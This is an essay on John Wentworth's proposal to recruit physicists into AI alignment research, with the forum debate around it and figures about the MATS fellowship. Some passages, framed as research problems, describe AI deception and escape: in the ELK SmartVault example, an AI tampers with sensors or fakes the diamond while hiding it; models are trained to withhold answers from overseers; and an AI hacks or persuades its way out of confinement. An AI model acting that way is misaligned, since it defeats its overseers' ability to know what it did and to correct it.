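# Should AI alignment recruit physicists and mathematicians rather than train many early-career researchers?

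## What did Wentworth propose, and why physicists?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. The field has no standard degree or career path. In 2024 newcomers entered through student groups, introductory courses, fellowships and short grants. Many of the student groups belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the main risks to humanity. One fellowship, MATS, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months.

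On 26 December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized this arrangement in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers debate alignment in public. He claimed that most alignment researchers avoid the problems that matter, largely because they lack the technical background to see how to approach them. He proposed that the field instead recruit people with roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc, a researcher in the first years after a doctorate.

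Wentworth is a theorist, and his research helps explain why he thinks of physicists. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, his year-end account of his approach, he aims to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction so that interpretability (research that explains what happens inside a neural network) works reliably. Researchers could then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and direct the system toward it. Most of his effort goes into natural abstraction, the idea that some ways of summarizing the world fit the world's own structure, so very different minds would arrive at them. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, puts the number of full-time researchers in this area at one to ten.

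His standard example is a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, and every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. Soon the only facts about the starting state that the observer can still use are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This holds for a superintelligence as well as a human, so both would describe the gas by the same few numbers. Wentworth wants similar results for concepts in general. With David Lorell he has developed a formal notion called a natural latent, which is roughly a summary that one can recover from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for everything one part reveals about another. In *The Plan* he suggests that natural latents may be the only rigorous source of "traction" on the core problem to date, by which he means a way to start on the problem and make progress, well short of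 solving it. He describes the search for the next source as wide open.

### Alice, Bob and the selection model

The post opens with the old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, whether or not it matters. He doesn't try to prove that alignment researchers do this, and the post is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects the claim. He writes that a proper case would run to hundreds of pages, so he takes the claim as given, links to earlier essays, and apologizes to the researchers he is describing, who are not his intended readers.

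His first explanation for streetlighting is a selection effect. Alice and Bob, two imaginary computer science graduates from a mid-tier university, join MATS or a similar program, or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she has no traction, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends his months on a technique called debate. He gets small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work improves humanity's chances. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it work on problems like Bob's. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might still be the right ones, but argues that the field would fill up with people working on them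 either way.

He sees the same effect inside companies. The head of an AI lab who wants to win the race to build human-level AI, and also needs a safety strategy, will listen to two experts who disagree and side with the one whose view lets the lab keep racing.

How convincing the story of Alice and Bob is depends partly on what their two problems are. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced ELK with the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The AI system that operates the vault predicts what the security camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. Yet the system must in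 some sense know about the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the tampered camera would show. ELK is the problem of training the system to report such facts honestly.

An obvious approach is to add a component that answers questions and train it on easy cases where people are sure of the answer, but this may not make it honest on the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two kinds of component would pass this training: a "direct translator", which puts what the system knows into human terms, and a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two score equally well if the human labelers never make a mistake, but if they do, training favors the simulator because it reproduces their mistakes. Shortly afterwards the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did this work, said in its announcement *Prizes for ELK proposals*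 that it could describe a failure case for every training strategy it had thought of.

Later work supports Alice's view that the problem is hard. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that any training method with no preference among equally capable systems may produce one that imitates its evaluators instead of an honest one. The proof assumes that the evaluators make no errors during training but would make some in situations outside it. The theorem means that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee honesty. Methods that look inside the model remain possible, and Friedl and colleagues list them among the things to try next.

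Some newcomers have also found work to do on ELK. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from ETH Zürich and MATS, Finke (2026) trained models to withhold their answers in a task about finding security flaws in code whenever they judged that the overseer did not know the answer. Other researchers can use these models to test ways of eliciting the withheld knowledge. Wentworth might well class a testbed as an easier problem than the core one, but it is tangible work on Alice's problem, and it came from MATS, a program he named in her story.

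Debate, Bob's subject, is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues describe training two AI systems by having them argue over the answer to a question and rewarding them according to a human judge's verdict. If this setup favors honesty, the systems could learn to be honest. The method assumes human judges reward correct answers reliably enough.

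Researchers have tested that assumption, with mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They did not improve after a conversation with a single AI adviser arguing for one answer. When weaker AI models acted as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the others had no comparable gain and some became less accurate.

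A reader on Wentworth's side could say that numbers like these are the kind of output that keeps Bob funded, and that scoring 57.6% on a choice between two statements is far from supervising a superintelligence. But debate is an odd example of an easy problem, because much of the research on it is mathematical theory, as Carro and colleagues note, including work on how two powerful systems can compete to convince a verifier with far less computing power.

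### Carol and the flinch

Selection explains who stays in the field, but Wentworth thinks individual newcomers also drift toward easy problems before any funder has had a chance to judge them. His example is Carol, who has started reading about ELK and has reached the difficulty with sensor tampering. In extreme cases tampering makes failures undetectable, so engineers cannot find a fault, fix it and try again, nor can they rely on the sensors to train the system. Carol briefly wonders whether the problem could be tackled without any accurate sensor feedback, which Wentworth considers her first thought about the real ELK problem. Within seconds she finds that she has nowhere to start and reflexively goes back to something easier, which he calls flinching away.

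Carol may later justify her work by adding a simplifying assumption and saying that the problem is impossible without it. She may also say that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that she is only working on near-term AI, which will hopefully solve the harder problems itself. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about the gap between the easier version and the full problem, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He sees little point in arguing with these justifications, since someone who gives up one will promptly find another.

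That makes the account hard to test. A researcher who picked a simpler problem for good reasons would say much the same things as Carol, and Wentworth offers no way to tell them apart. Some commenters doubted that the flinch happens at all, or that greater technical skill would cure it.

### The case for recruiting physicists

These explanations could have led to other remedies. If funders reward the wrong things, one might change how they give out money. If researchers give up too quickly, one might teach them persistence. Wentworth goes after traction itself, because he thinks it deals with both troubles. Someone who sees a way into a hard problem is unlikely to flinch from it, and will also have progress to show when the grant runs out. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

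1. To be useful, the field needs people who have traction on the core hard problems, the obstacles that stand in the way of aligning AI much smarter than people.
2. Traction takes broad technical knowledge and ability at about the level of a physics postdoc.
3. Short training cannot replace years of technical study.
4. EA student clubs, the main source of recruits in recent years, mostly supply typical science and engineering undergraduates, who are below that level.
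5. So the field should recruit people who already have the knowledge.

Wentworth also says the recruits should form a community mostly separate from the existing field, because the existing field would reward them for streetlighting too. He thinks this might happen without much help, since people who work on the core problems like to talk to one another. His example is ILIAD, a 2024 conference on mathematical theory for alignment.

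Wentworth's evidence that physicists make progress is his own experience. He says that once they understand the hard parts, they tend to see immediately where to start, and that most people at ILIAD did not seem likely to flinch from the hard problems. He does not say how many physicists have tried, how they compare with people from other backgrounds, or what the ILIAD attendees had achieved. ILIAD was also a conference on alignment theory, so it probably attracted people who find such problems approachable, whether or not their training was the reason.

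The other premises have similar support. Wentworth says he has tried to train people and now believes there is no substitute for years of study, but he gives no details of the attempts. His account of the student clubs is also an impression, and Ryan Kidd of MATS disputed it with figures from the program. Wentworth works through only one of the core hard problems, ELK, and doesn't list the others, which matters because researchers disagree about what they are.

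In the comments, Wentworth said that physics postdocs tend to be very intelligent, which he considers necessary, but that he chose them as his example mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. He explained that people usually start to make progress when some part of the alignment problem reminds them of something they already know and they try the tools that work there. Someone who knows more tools has more chances of finding a match. Wentworth's use of gases to think about concepts is a fair example of this method.

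He ranks doctorates by the same reasoning. In the post, he says a PhD in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not give general skill comparable to that from a physics PhD. In a reply to the researcher Abram Demski, he calls mathematics PhDs "high variance" because many are narrow.

Wentworth does not care about the credential. He has only an undergraduate degree, and he thinks self-study can in principle supply most of what a person needs, although people who try it often run out of motivation. For practice, he suggests picking interesting unsolved problems, preferably outside AI, and working on them for a while. His view of self-study fits with his remark about years of study as long as the self-study also takes years. He doubts that a course or a three-month program is enough.

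### Technical depth, career stage and choice of problem

People arguing about the post often conflate technical depth, career stage, and what a person works on after joining the field. Wentworth's standard for recruits is technical depth, meaning the range of mathematics and science that a person can bring to an unfamiliar problem. It does not depend on seniority. A 23-year-old who has spent years on applied mathematics could meet it, while a software engineer with two decades of experience might not. A postdoc is fairly junior in academic physics.

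Technical depth also doesn't determine which problems a researcher works on. A physicist who joins an AI company may spend all day running experiments on current models, which Wentworth thinks the field already does too much of. He also doesn't equate the hard problems with pure theory. He writes that theorists are not the only people making progress, and in the comments he said that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

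Recruiting physicists and training newcomers are therefore not strict alternatives, because physicists are new to alignment and have to learn about it somewhere. A physics PhD student who studies field theory commented under the post that they wanted to help but had no concrete research ideas yet. Some readers suggested MATS, or PIBBSS, which is a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines. Another objected that MATS would use up energy and hope the student could have put into real research, and thought $30,000 a year to think about the problem from scratch would be a better start.

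## Is a lack of technical skill why researchers choose easier problems?

Recruiting physicists would fix the field only if researchers avoid the hard problems because they lack technical skill. Many commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* doubted that this is the reason. Some thought researchers choose easier problems for good reasons, and others blamed how the field distributes money and prestige. A few agreed that something is missing but didn't think a physics doctorate would provide it.

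### Whether researchers flinch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, asked whether anything like the scene with Carol actually happens. He argued that even on a cynical view of researchers, people in the field win approval by pointing out new difficulties such as sensor tampering, so Carol had a motive to keep looking at hers. The commenter tsvibt, who has spent about a decade on the core problems, replied that it absolutely happens. He wrote that five years earlier, people had said almost openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would find something vaguely related to AI safety and try to get it funded.

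That testimony only partly supports Wentworth. People who say a problem is too difficult for them may well lack skill, but people who say they need to eat and have friends are describing incentives. If they can state that reason, they chose the easier problem deliberately rather than flinching from the harder one by reflex.

Stein-Perlman granted that some researchers pick problems largely because the problems are tractable, or because they hope to get early advanced AI systems to do good alignment research. But he thought nearly all the researchers he knew were trying to solve the big problem, and about 90% of them were doing work that looked useful for it. He named Redwood Research, METR and ARC as organizations doing good work, and said academia or MATS might be different. He also argued that if Wentworth were right and the research directions of Stein-Perlman's friends were hopeless,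 Wentworth should be able to convince them of it, and he was fairly sure Wentworth couldn't. He thought it would be surprising if researchers flinched from valid arguments about every kind of useless work.

According to tsvibt, this is less surprising than it sounds, because one flinch can distort many later judgments. He imagined someone attached to the idea of keeping an AI safe by sealing it off from the world. When others show that a very capable AI could hack or persuade its way out, this person saves the idea by quietly assuming that no AI will be that capable. Because of that assumption, the person also misses what is wrong with releasing AI systems in stages and recalling any that behave badly.

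Wentworth described a milder pattern from his own experience, in which researchers usually accept that their approach falls far short of a solution but still believe the work is valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution. He objected that designing a part for a solution nobody has yet worked out is itself difficult, and that these researchers have not done the work it requires.

As long as every defense of the research counts as a rationalization, the only way forward is to decide separately whether the research is useful. Wentworth sent readers to other essays for that question. Flinching can't help answer it, though it might explain why some researchers got the answer wrong once readers know what the answer is.

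The version from tsvibt is easier to test. If attachment to one plan blinds people to a whole class of flaws, researchers should miss those flaws in other people's plans too, even when they have nothing at stake. Someone could check this by giving researchers unfamiliar proposals known to have such flaws.

Wentworth mentions some evidence from outside alignment, a workshop where Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, had people try to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Wentworth reports that participants apparently repeated one of Carol's rationalizations very reliably, adding a simplifying assumption and then saying the puzzle was impossible without it. Nobody's funding depended on the puzzles, so funding incentives are a poor explanation. The game doesn't require applied mathematics either, so the mistake looks more like a habit that people could learn to notice.

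Wentworth's own history supports the same conclusion. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (July 2022), he advised researchers to tackle the most important problems in the field, and expected that those who weren't already convinced would have to learn this the hard way, as he had before he started on alignment. At the time, he presented the obstacle as something people get past through experience. Perhaps they also need years of technical study, but the 2022 advice gives no reason to think that study alone stops them from choosing easier problems.

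### Good reasons to work on an easier problem

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritizing tractable problems. A problem that matters ten times as much as another is still a worse choice if progress on it is fifty times less likely. That isn't true if the easier problem is worth nothing, and Wentworth comes close to saying this about Bob's problem, since he thinks Bob has made no progress on any probable bottleneck. So Wentworth and Kwa could agree on how to choose problems and still disagree about what partial progress is worth, which better training in physics wouldn't resolve.

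Kwa also pointed out that simplifying a problem is a standard way to solve it. For example, the impossibility proof for ELK by Friedl and colleagues generously assumed error-free training, and the central difficulty remained. Wentworth's gas in a box is also far simpler than a mind. A simplification can help when it keeps the feature that made the original problem hard, so adding an assumption doesn't by itself show that Carol has avoided the difficulty.

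Some researchers make the opposite mistake and stay with a doomed agenda for too long, which Kwa considered about as common. If he is right, urging everyone to keep facing the hardest problem would help some researchers but make others even slower to give up an agenda that isn't working.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, sympathized with the charge that most prosaic alignment work (mostly experimental work on current kinds of AI systems) is streetlighting, but he denied that this condemns the field. He argued that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. He compared alignment with research on making AI more capable, where some specialists in language and vision insisted for years that neural networks only matched surface patterns and made no progress on real understanding. They kept saying so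 well into the era of GPT models, when even skeptics had to concede that the networks were major progress.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment the poor work is also what spreads. He proposed identifying poor work by asking whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, after many things had changed in ways nobody can yet predict. He thought prosaic alignment failed this test.

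Gao replied that, for a long time, the most popular work on AI capabilities was not the work that succeeded. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and an important paper on how performance improves with scale got almost no attention when it came out. This is a good reply to the claim that a field can't progress if its researchers celebrate the wrong work. It answers Wentworth's worry about newcomers less well, because they may still learn to copy that work. Capabilities researchers could also see their models improve, whereas alignment researchers may have no comparable signal.

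Gao and Wentworth came closest to agreeing about interpretability. Gao thought it was where GPT-2 had once been, when nobody could tell whether it was a first step or a dead end. Wentworth basically agreed. He said that 90% of interpretability was poor too, but that the pressures on what spreads there "don't seem too bad", so his main doubt was the lack of time. He doesn't usually count interpretability as prosaic alignment, so his charge doesn't cover this large and popular area. Another commenter, though, who had earlier complained that too many junior researchers go into interpretability, saw it as a case of the same failure that Wentworth describes.

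Ryan Kidd of MATS defended both research areas in the story of Alice and Bob. He called Wentworth's judgment of them "massively overconfident" and denied that worst-case theoretical objections had ruled out a practical mix of methods. Wentworth had written an earlier essay about worlds where trial and error fails, and Kidd replied that people often end up in such worlds because they stop at the first apparent hurdle. He thought Alice may have given up on ELK too early.

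Kidd cited two papers from 2024 as examples of what exploratory work can produce. One was on latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb a model's internal activity to bring out bad behavior and then train the model to behave well anyway. The other was on debate between more persuasive models. Both lines of work look less settled in 2026 than either man's position suggests. Carro and colleagues got mixed results for debate, which support Kidd's case for trying things when people are the judges but leave a problem for anyone who wants to use cheap AI judges to supervise stronger systems.

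Theoretical work on ELK now gives Wentworth's view more support. Kidd had accepted that a theorem could rule out a whole class of solutions, but said that no such theorem applied to ELK. The 2026 proof is close to such a theorem for methods that rely only on feedback about behavior, though it doesn't show that they will all fail in practice. Latent adversarial training is hard to classify because it intervenes inside the model but still uses behavior to evaluate the result.

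### Patience, judgment and feedback

The commenter aysja agreed with Wentworth that very few people are suited to the hard problems but disagreed about what makes them suitable. aysja thought the scarce traits were good judgment about what makes sense, the ability to form new concepts, and above all a willingness to stay confused for years. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up many times, including the week before he found it. Such researchers also need, in aysja's view, enough drive to resist social and financial pressure while they have nothing to publish. aysja advised against putting physics postdocs from good universities in a room and hoping for progress, and thought that the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality by Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been one of the more effective ways to recruit.

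Raemon found this appealing but worried about survivorship bias, because he had only seen aysja cite successes. Many obsessive people have presumably spent years on the wrong thing, and historians have little reason to write about them. He also hadn't seen promising work from people who tried to work this way but weren't visibly very intelligent. He preferred people with these traits who can either pay for their own research or find a way to make it understandable to others as they go.

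His condition about money matters because, as another commenter pointed out, funders can't easily tell whom to support if good work stays unreadable to outsiders for years. That commenter also said that Einstein had worked largely alone and might have gone faster with collaborators. Others corrected this, noting that he sent more than 14,500 letters and that his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him find the geometry for general relativity. Grossmann's help fits Wentworth's view, since Einstein lacked a mathematical tool at that point.

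Another criticism is that alignment theorists have few of the experiments that help physicists succeed by correcting their mistakes. One commenter argued that theorists working on the hard problems have no reliable way to tell whether their work is heading toward something useful, and might produce attractive mathematics with no application. This is a particular concern for ELK, the problem Wentworth chose, because sensor tampering could take away the advantage physicists have from checking ideas against experiment.

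A supporter of Wentworth's research answered that at least his work on natural abstractions can be checked against evidence. Experiments suggest that different AI models represent the world in similar ways, even on unfamiliar data, much as he would predict. The critic replied that this is not enough, because Wentworth's plan also needs advanced AI systems to rely on those shared concepts so heavily that people could use them to redirect a system's goals. The critic thought that extremely unlikely. Researchers can therefore use current models to test the first part of the theory, but they mostly can't yet test the part that would make it useful for alignment.

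In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), tsvibt described the work in terms closer to aysja's than to Wentworth's. He told researchers to defer as little as possible and to doubt their own ideas until they understand why those ideas can't work. He also told them to practice inventing complete proposals for safe AI and breaking them, five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He warned that important problems tend to be hard to explain to outsiders, and so attract less funding, mentorship and collaboration. He gave no evidence for any of this, and said he didn't know how well his own attempts at mentoring had worked.

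The advice also applies to mathematicians. Minds are large and complicated, and tsvibt thinks that people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" are still under the streetlight. In the comments he imagined ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. In his analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Most agent foundations research, the mathematical theory of agents and goals, is like mathematicians "screwing around", which would eventually produce the calculus a moon mission needs but would take a very long time. This is a problem for the plan to recruit people for their mathematical tools, because these recruits may also work on whatever their tools handle well.

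### The LessWrong review

LessWrong users review older posts each year and vote on which have lasting value. *Voting results for the 2024 review* reports that 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted. Kwa gave Wentworth's post −4 points, objecting that the field was growing every year, including many approaches in agent foundations, and that Wentworth had made factual errors about who attends MATS. He agreed that AI labs have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. But he read about 80% of the post as someone who likes physics-style approaches complaining that the average researcher has different tastes. The organizer picked out his review as one of the most interesting when announcing the results.

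A second reviewer dismissed the post as armchair psychology about opponents and found nothing insightful in the advice to recruit smarter people. A third praised the accounts of streetlighting and flinching and the criticism of student recruitment, but did not mention physicists. That reviewer gave the post +4 rather than +9 because people with good research taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at a solution.

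### Telling skill from incentives

Kwa attributes bad choices of problem to incentives, and he proposes changing both what the field rewards and the venues where researchers present their work. Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob is also partly about incentives, since funders reward Bob for visible results. But Wentworth expects better-trained people to make progress on hard problems even under those incentives.

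Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, said in 2026 that his group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023, but left them unpublished and continued with theory about agents made up of other agents. He thinks the capabilities work would have brought growth, money and fame. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and raising funds until its funding improved in 2026. He added that intelligence doesn't protect people from such pressures, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. His case differs somewhat from Bob's, since his group was turning down capabilities work rather than an easier kind of alignment work, but it shows what people may give up by making an unfashionable choice, even when they have ideas to pursue.

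Some newcomers, whatever their training, may also have avoided the core problems because the best-known group working on them had given up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered agent foundations. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who liked Wentworth's post, said that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed.

A fair test would vary training and funding separately. A funder could offer grants to physics postdocs and typical computer science graduates, randomly assigning people in each group to either a few months of funding with results expected or several years without that expectation. The informative cases are postdocs on short grants and graduates on long ones. If Wentworth is right, many of the postdocs would take on core problems and find a way to start, while most of the graduates would drift away from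 those problems despite the extra time. If incentives are the main cause, short grants would push the postdocs toward easy results, and long grants would draw the graduates to harder problems. If both causes matter, the comparison would show which has the larger effect.

The funder would also have to recruit both groups in the same way, to avoid the self-selection that probably shaped who attended ILIAD. Someone would then have to decide which problems count as core. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize that conference, calls research on debate vitally important. Judges who didn't know the grantees' backgrounds could rate each project, but if they disagreed as much as he and Wentworth do, the result might depend on which judges the funder chose.

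## Whom do programs like MATS train, and why do their backers defend them?

Alice and Bob, the two computer science graduates in Wentworth's story, start out in MATS or a program like it. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that Wentworth had the wrong idea of who takes part. Kidd finished a PhD in physics, the discipline Wentworth wants to recruit from, at the University of Queensland in 2022. He also organized the effective altruism group there, the kind of student club Wentworth blames, from 2017 to 2021.

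### How MATS works

Mentors make the final choice of participants, or fellows. According to MATS, applicants to its winter 2027 program choose one or more of seven tracks, including theory, empirical research and policy, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical-track applicants then take one or two standardized assessments, which can include a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants who pass these stages apply to individual "streams", each a research agenda led by one or more mentors. The mentors often interview applicants or set them a trial task, then rank the ones they want. A matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' own and gives each successful applicant a single offer.

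The main program is a full-time research project of about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with a $19,200 stipend and free housing. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager who helps them plan and get unstuck. They write a research plan midway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can get another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said that roughly 75% of participants continue into this extension. Most fellows therefore get nine months or more, which is longer than Alice and Bob had but far less than the years of study Wentworth thinks people need.

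Fellows' research topics also depend on their mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists a stream in agent foundations led by Abram Demski, who judges an applicant's fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". ARC, where researchers first described ELK, asked for people with a strong mathematical background to help explain neural networks from theory. Researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pooled their places in a "megastream" of experimental work. Dozens of them pitch projects, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and those who get funding to continue usually finish as first or joint first author of a paper. A newcomer drawn to Alice's kind of problem could work with a suitable mentor at MATS if that mentor accepted them.

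### Who gets in

Wentworth thinks student clubs fill the field with typical science undergraduates. Kidd answered that undergraduates made up only about 20% of participants in the previous four or so programs, and that about half of accepted applicants were working professionals. In the latest round, AI safety student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind, in order, personal recommendations, posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong and the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours.

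The undergraduate share seems to have been smaller before that. In May 2023, MATS put it at 10% and described the median participant as a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. Postdocs made up about 10%.

So MATS does not mostly train undergraduates. Kidd's figures are weaker evidence against the claim that student clubs are where people first get drawn in. Someone who joined a club at 19 and then spent four years as a software engineer would count as a working professional, and might well have applied because a friend from the club recommended MATS. In 2023, MATS said that its participants generally came from AI safety and effective altruism communities. The figures also describe career stage, whereas Wentworth's standard is technical depth. A master's student in machine learning is no longer an undergraduate but would still have less technical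 depth than the physics postdoc Wentworth uses as a benchmark.

Another commenter was more worried about what newcomers learn before they apply. BlueDot, which runs the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, had dropped its module on agent foundations, and the commenter thought its course now steered people toward experimental work at AI labs.

MATS has grown since that exchange. The summer 2026 program was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS added an autumn program that year as part of a move to three programs a year. It has also become more selective. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round of open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. However, mentors may choose people for their speed at experiments rather than the breadth Wentworth wants. Physicists can apply, since the call for winter 2027 invited technical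 researchers with no experience of machine learning, as long as they could show strong reasoning and research potential.

### The case for training newcomers

Well before Wentworth's post, critics had accused AI safety training programs of "mass movement building", or growing the field so fast that it produced more researchers than jobs, helped the AI industry, and filled up with naive or overly deferential people. In 2023 MATS accepted that these were real dangers and explained how it tried to limit them. Some alumni had started teams that hired others, including the safety lab Apollo Research. MATS believed most participants would have gone into AI anyway, and it guessed that one more safety researcher was worth 5 to 10 more people working on AI capabilities. To discourage deference, it made participants write down which threat from AI their project addressed and how the work would help.

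That last exercise might help Carol, the newcomer who flinches from the hard part of ELK, if she has never thought about the gap between her project and the full problem. It would do little if, as Wentworth expects, she already had a rationalization ready.

The case for MATS also depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive. In the discussion under its 2023 post, MATS said it had been trying since the previous summer to "parallelize" the field by having many people pursue different lines of research at once. It thought slower, more careful growth would make sense if advanced AI were a long way off, but MATS expected it soon. Wentworth also thinks time is short, but he draws a different conclusion because he thinks work on the wrong problems doesn't add up to a solution, however many people do it.

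Employers gave MATS another reason to train newcomers. For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. They sorted researchers into rough types. "Connectors" develop new ideas that link theory with experiment, and often start organizations to pursue them. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. "Amplifiers" know enough to follow the research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

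Most organizations wanted iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies had more ideas for experiments than people to run them. Small organizations usually existed to pursue one connector's ideas and had little use for a second. Those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. According to yams, a common wish was for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two connectors. One interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

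In the comments, yams compared alignment to physics just after relativity, when "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work", a line that ex-physicists working on alignment attribute to Paul Dirac. If alignment is at that stage, it can use many competent people who are not exceptional. But the comparison assumes that someone has already found alignment's equivalent of relativity, and Wentworth thinks nobody has.

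In the report, yams and colleagues agree with Wentworth that the skills usually take years to develop. They wrote that the main program, then ten weeks long, is too short to teach them, so MATS looks for people who are "90 percent of the way there". But they disagree with Wentworth about what people should do in those years. They thought it nearly impossible to hire connectors from outside, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a long time doing it, in conversation with others in the field. Wentworth thinks the best preparation is broad knowledge of applied mathematics, and he would keep his recruits mostly away from those conversations.

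But employers' wishes are a poor guide to what the field needs. A reader objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founding new organizations. It also noted in its report that most jobs and money were in prosaic alignment, so there were few openings for people doing other kinds of theory. Wentworth could attribute this to his selection effect, in which organizations built around tractable problems hire more people to work on them.

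Funders showed a similar preference. Those who supported independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals within a few established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas. The interviews were anonymous, so it is unclear whether this view was held by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder that also helped pay for MATS, or by the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to individual researchers. A funder with this preference has reason to back MATS, where newcomers join a mentor's existing agenda. Wentworth would point out that the same preference makes it hard for anyone to get funding for research outside the established directions.

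### What the alumni figures show

MATS says that more than 630 researchers had been through its program by August 2026. On its page for applicants, it reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It also counts more than 215 research publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations. MATS doesn't give a survey date or response rate for the 75% figure, so readers can't tell how it treated alumni who had fallen out of touch.

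If the figure is about right, it's a good employment record. It's less clear how much credit MATS deserves, because the program picks people who are nearly ready to work in the field, and some of them would have entered it anyway. Comparing participants with applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected would give a better estimate of the program's effect.

Wentworth's objection would stand even if the programs had a large effect on careers. Bob would improve all of these numbers, since he has a job in alignment and publishes papers that others working on debate can cite. Alice might have made the better decision by giving up on ELK, but she would add nothing to the publication count and might not be among the 75%. Citations show that other researchers found a paper useful, which is reassuring only if those researchers work on problems that matter.

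### A physicist asks for directions

Tahp, the physics PhD student who asked for advice under Wentworth's post, was close to the kind of recruit Wentworth had in mind. Tahp had a record of taking on projects without enough background and figuring them out, and was willing to be an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions while learning the material. Tahp's only lead was to find something interesting at MATS and apply, but that sounded like a good way to end up streetlighting.

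Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought MATS was still plausibly a good option because Tahp would hear the arguments for different research directions. He agreed that some projects there were useless, and gave those of Wentworth, who has mentored at MATS, as an example. But he thought a fellow could argue with people about priorities during the program and drop the useless work afterwards. Kidd also saw MATS as a way for someone with no clear plan to learn one area deeply and pick up a little about a dozen others from their peers.

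According to tsvibt, dropping the work afterwards would not be so easy. He imagined Tahp finishing the program and then worrying about the extension, a grant application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which organization to join, and whether to work on evaluations or red teaming. He advised Tahp to start from scratch instead, by talking to other physicists, attacking the problem with familiar tools, and reading the existing field as if studying aliens. When someone pointed out that Tahp was currently doing physics, so even a useless MATS project would not take them away from useful alignment work, tsvibt answered that the social pressure toward streetlighting (working on what is tractable rather than what matters) would outlast the program. A follow-up study of past fellows could check this by recording how many changed direction after their projects ended.

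The two sides disagreed less about funding. A junior researcher wrote that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. In this person's view, one good paper is worth having because it shows that someone can do safety research and makes the next application easier. But the researcher had been much happier since stopping, and would have stopped sooner without short grants that required visible progress.

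Short grants discourage work on hard problems, even when both the grant holder and the funder want that work done. Someone with six months of money may have to apply for more after four, so they need a problem that gives results by then. The researcher suggested that people with stable funding, such as PhD students, should give learning a higher priority.

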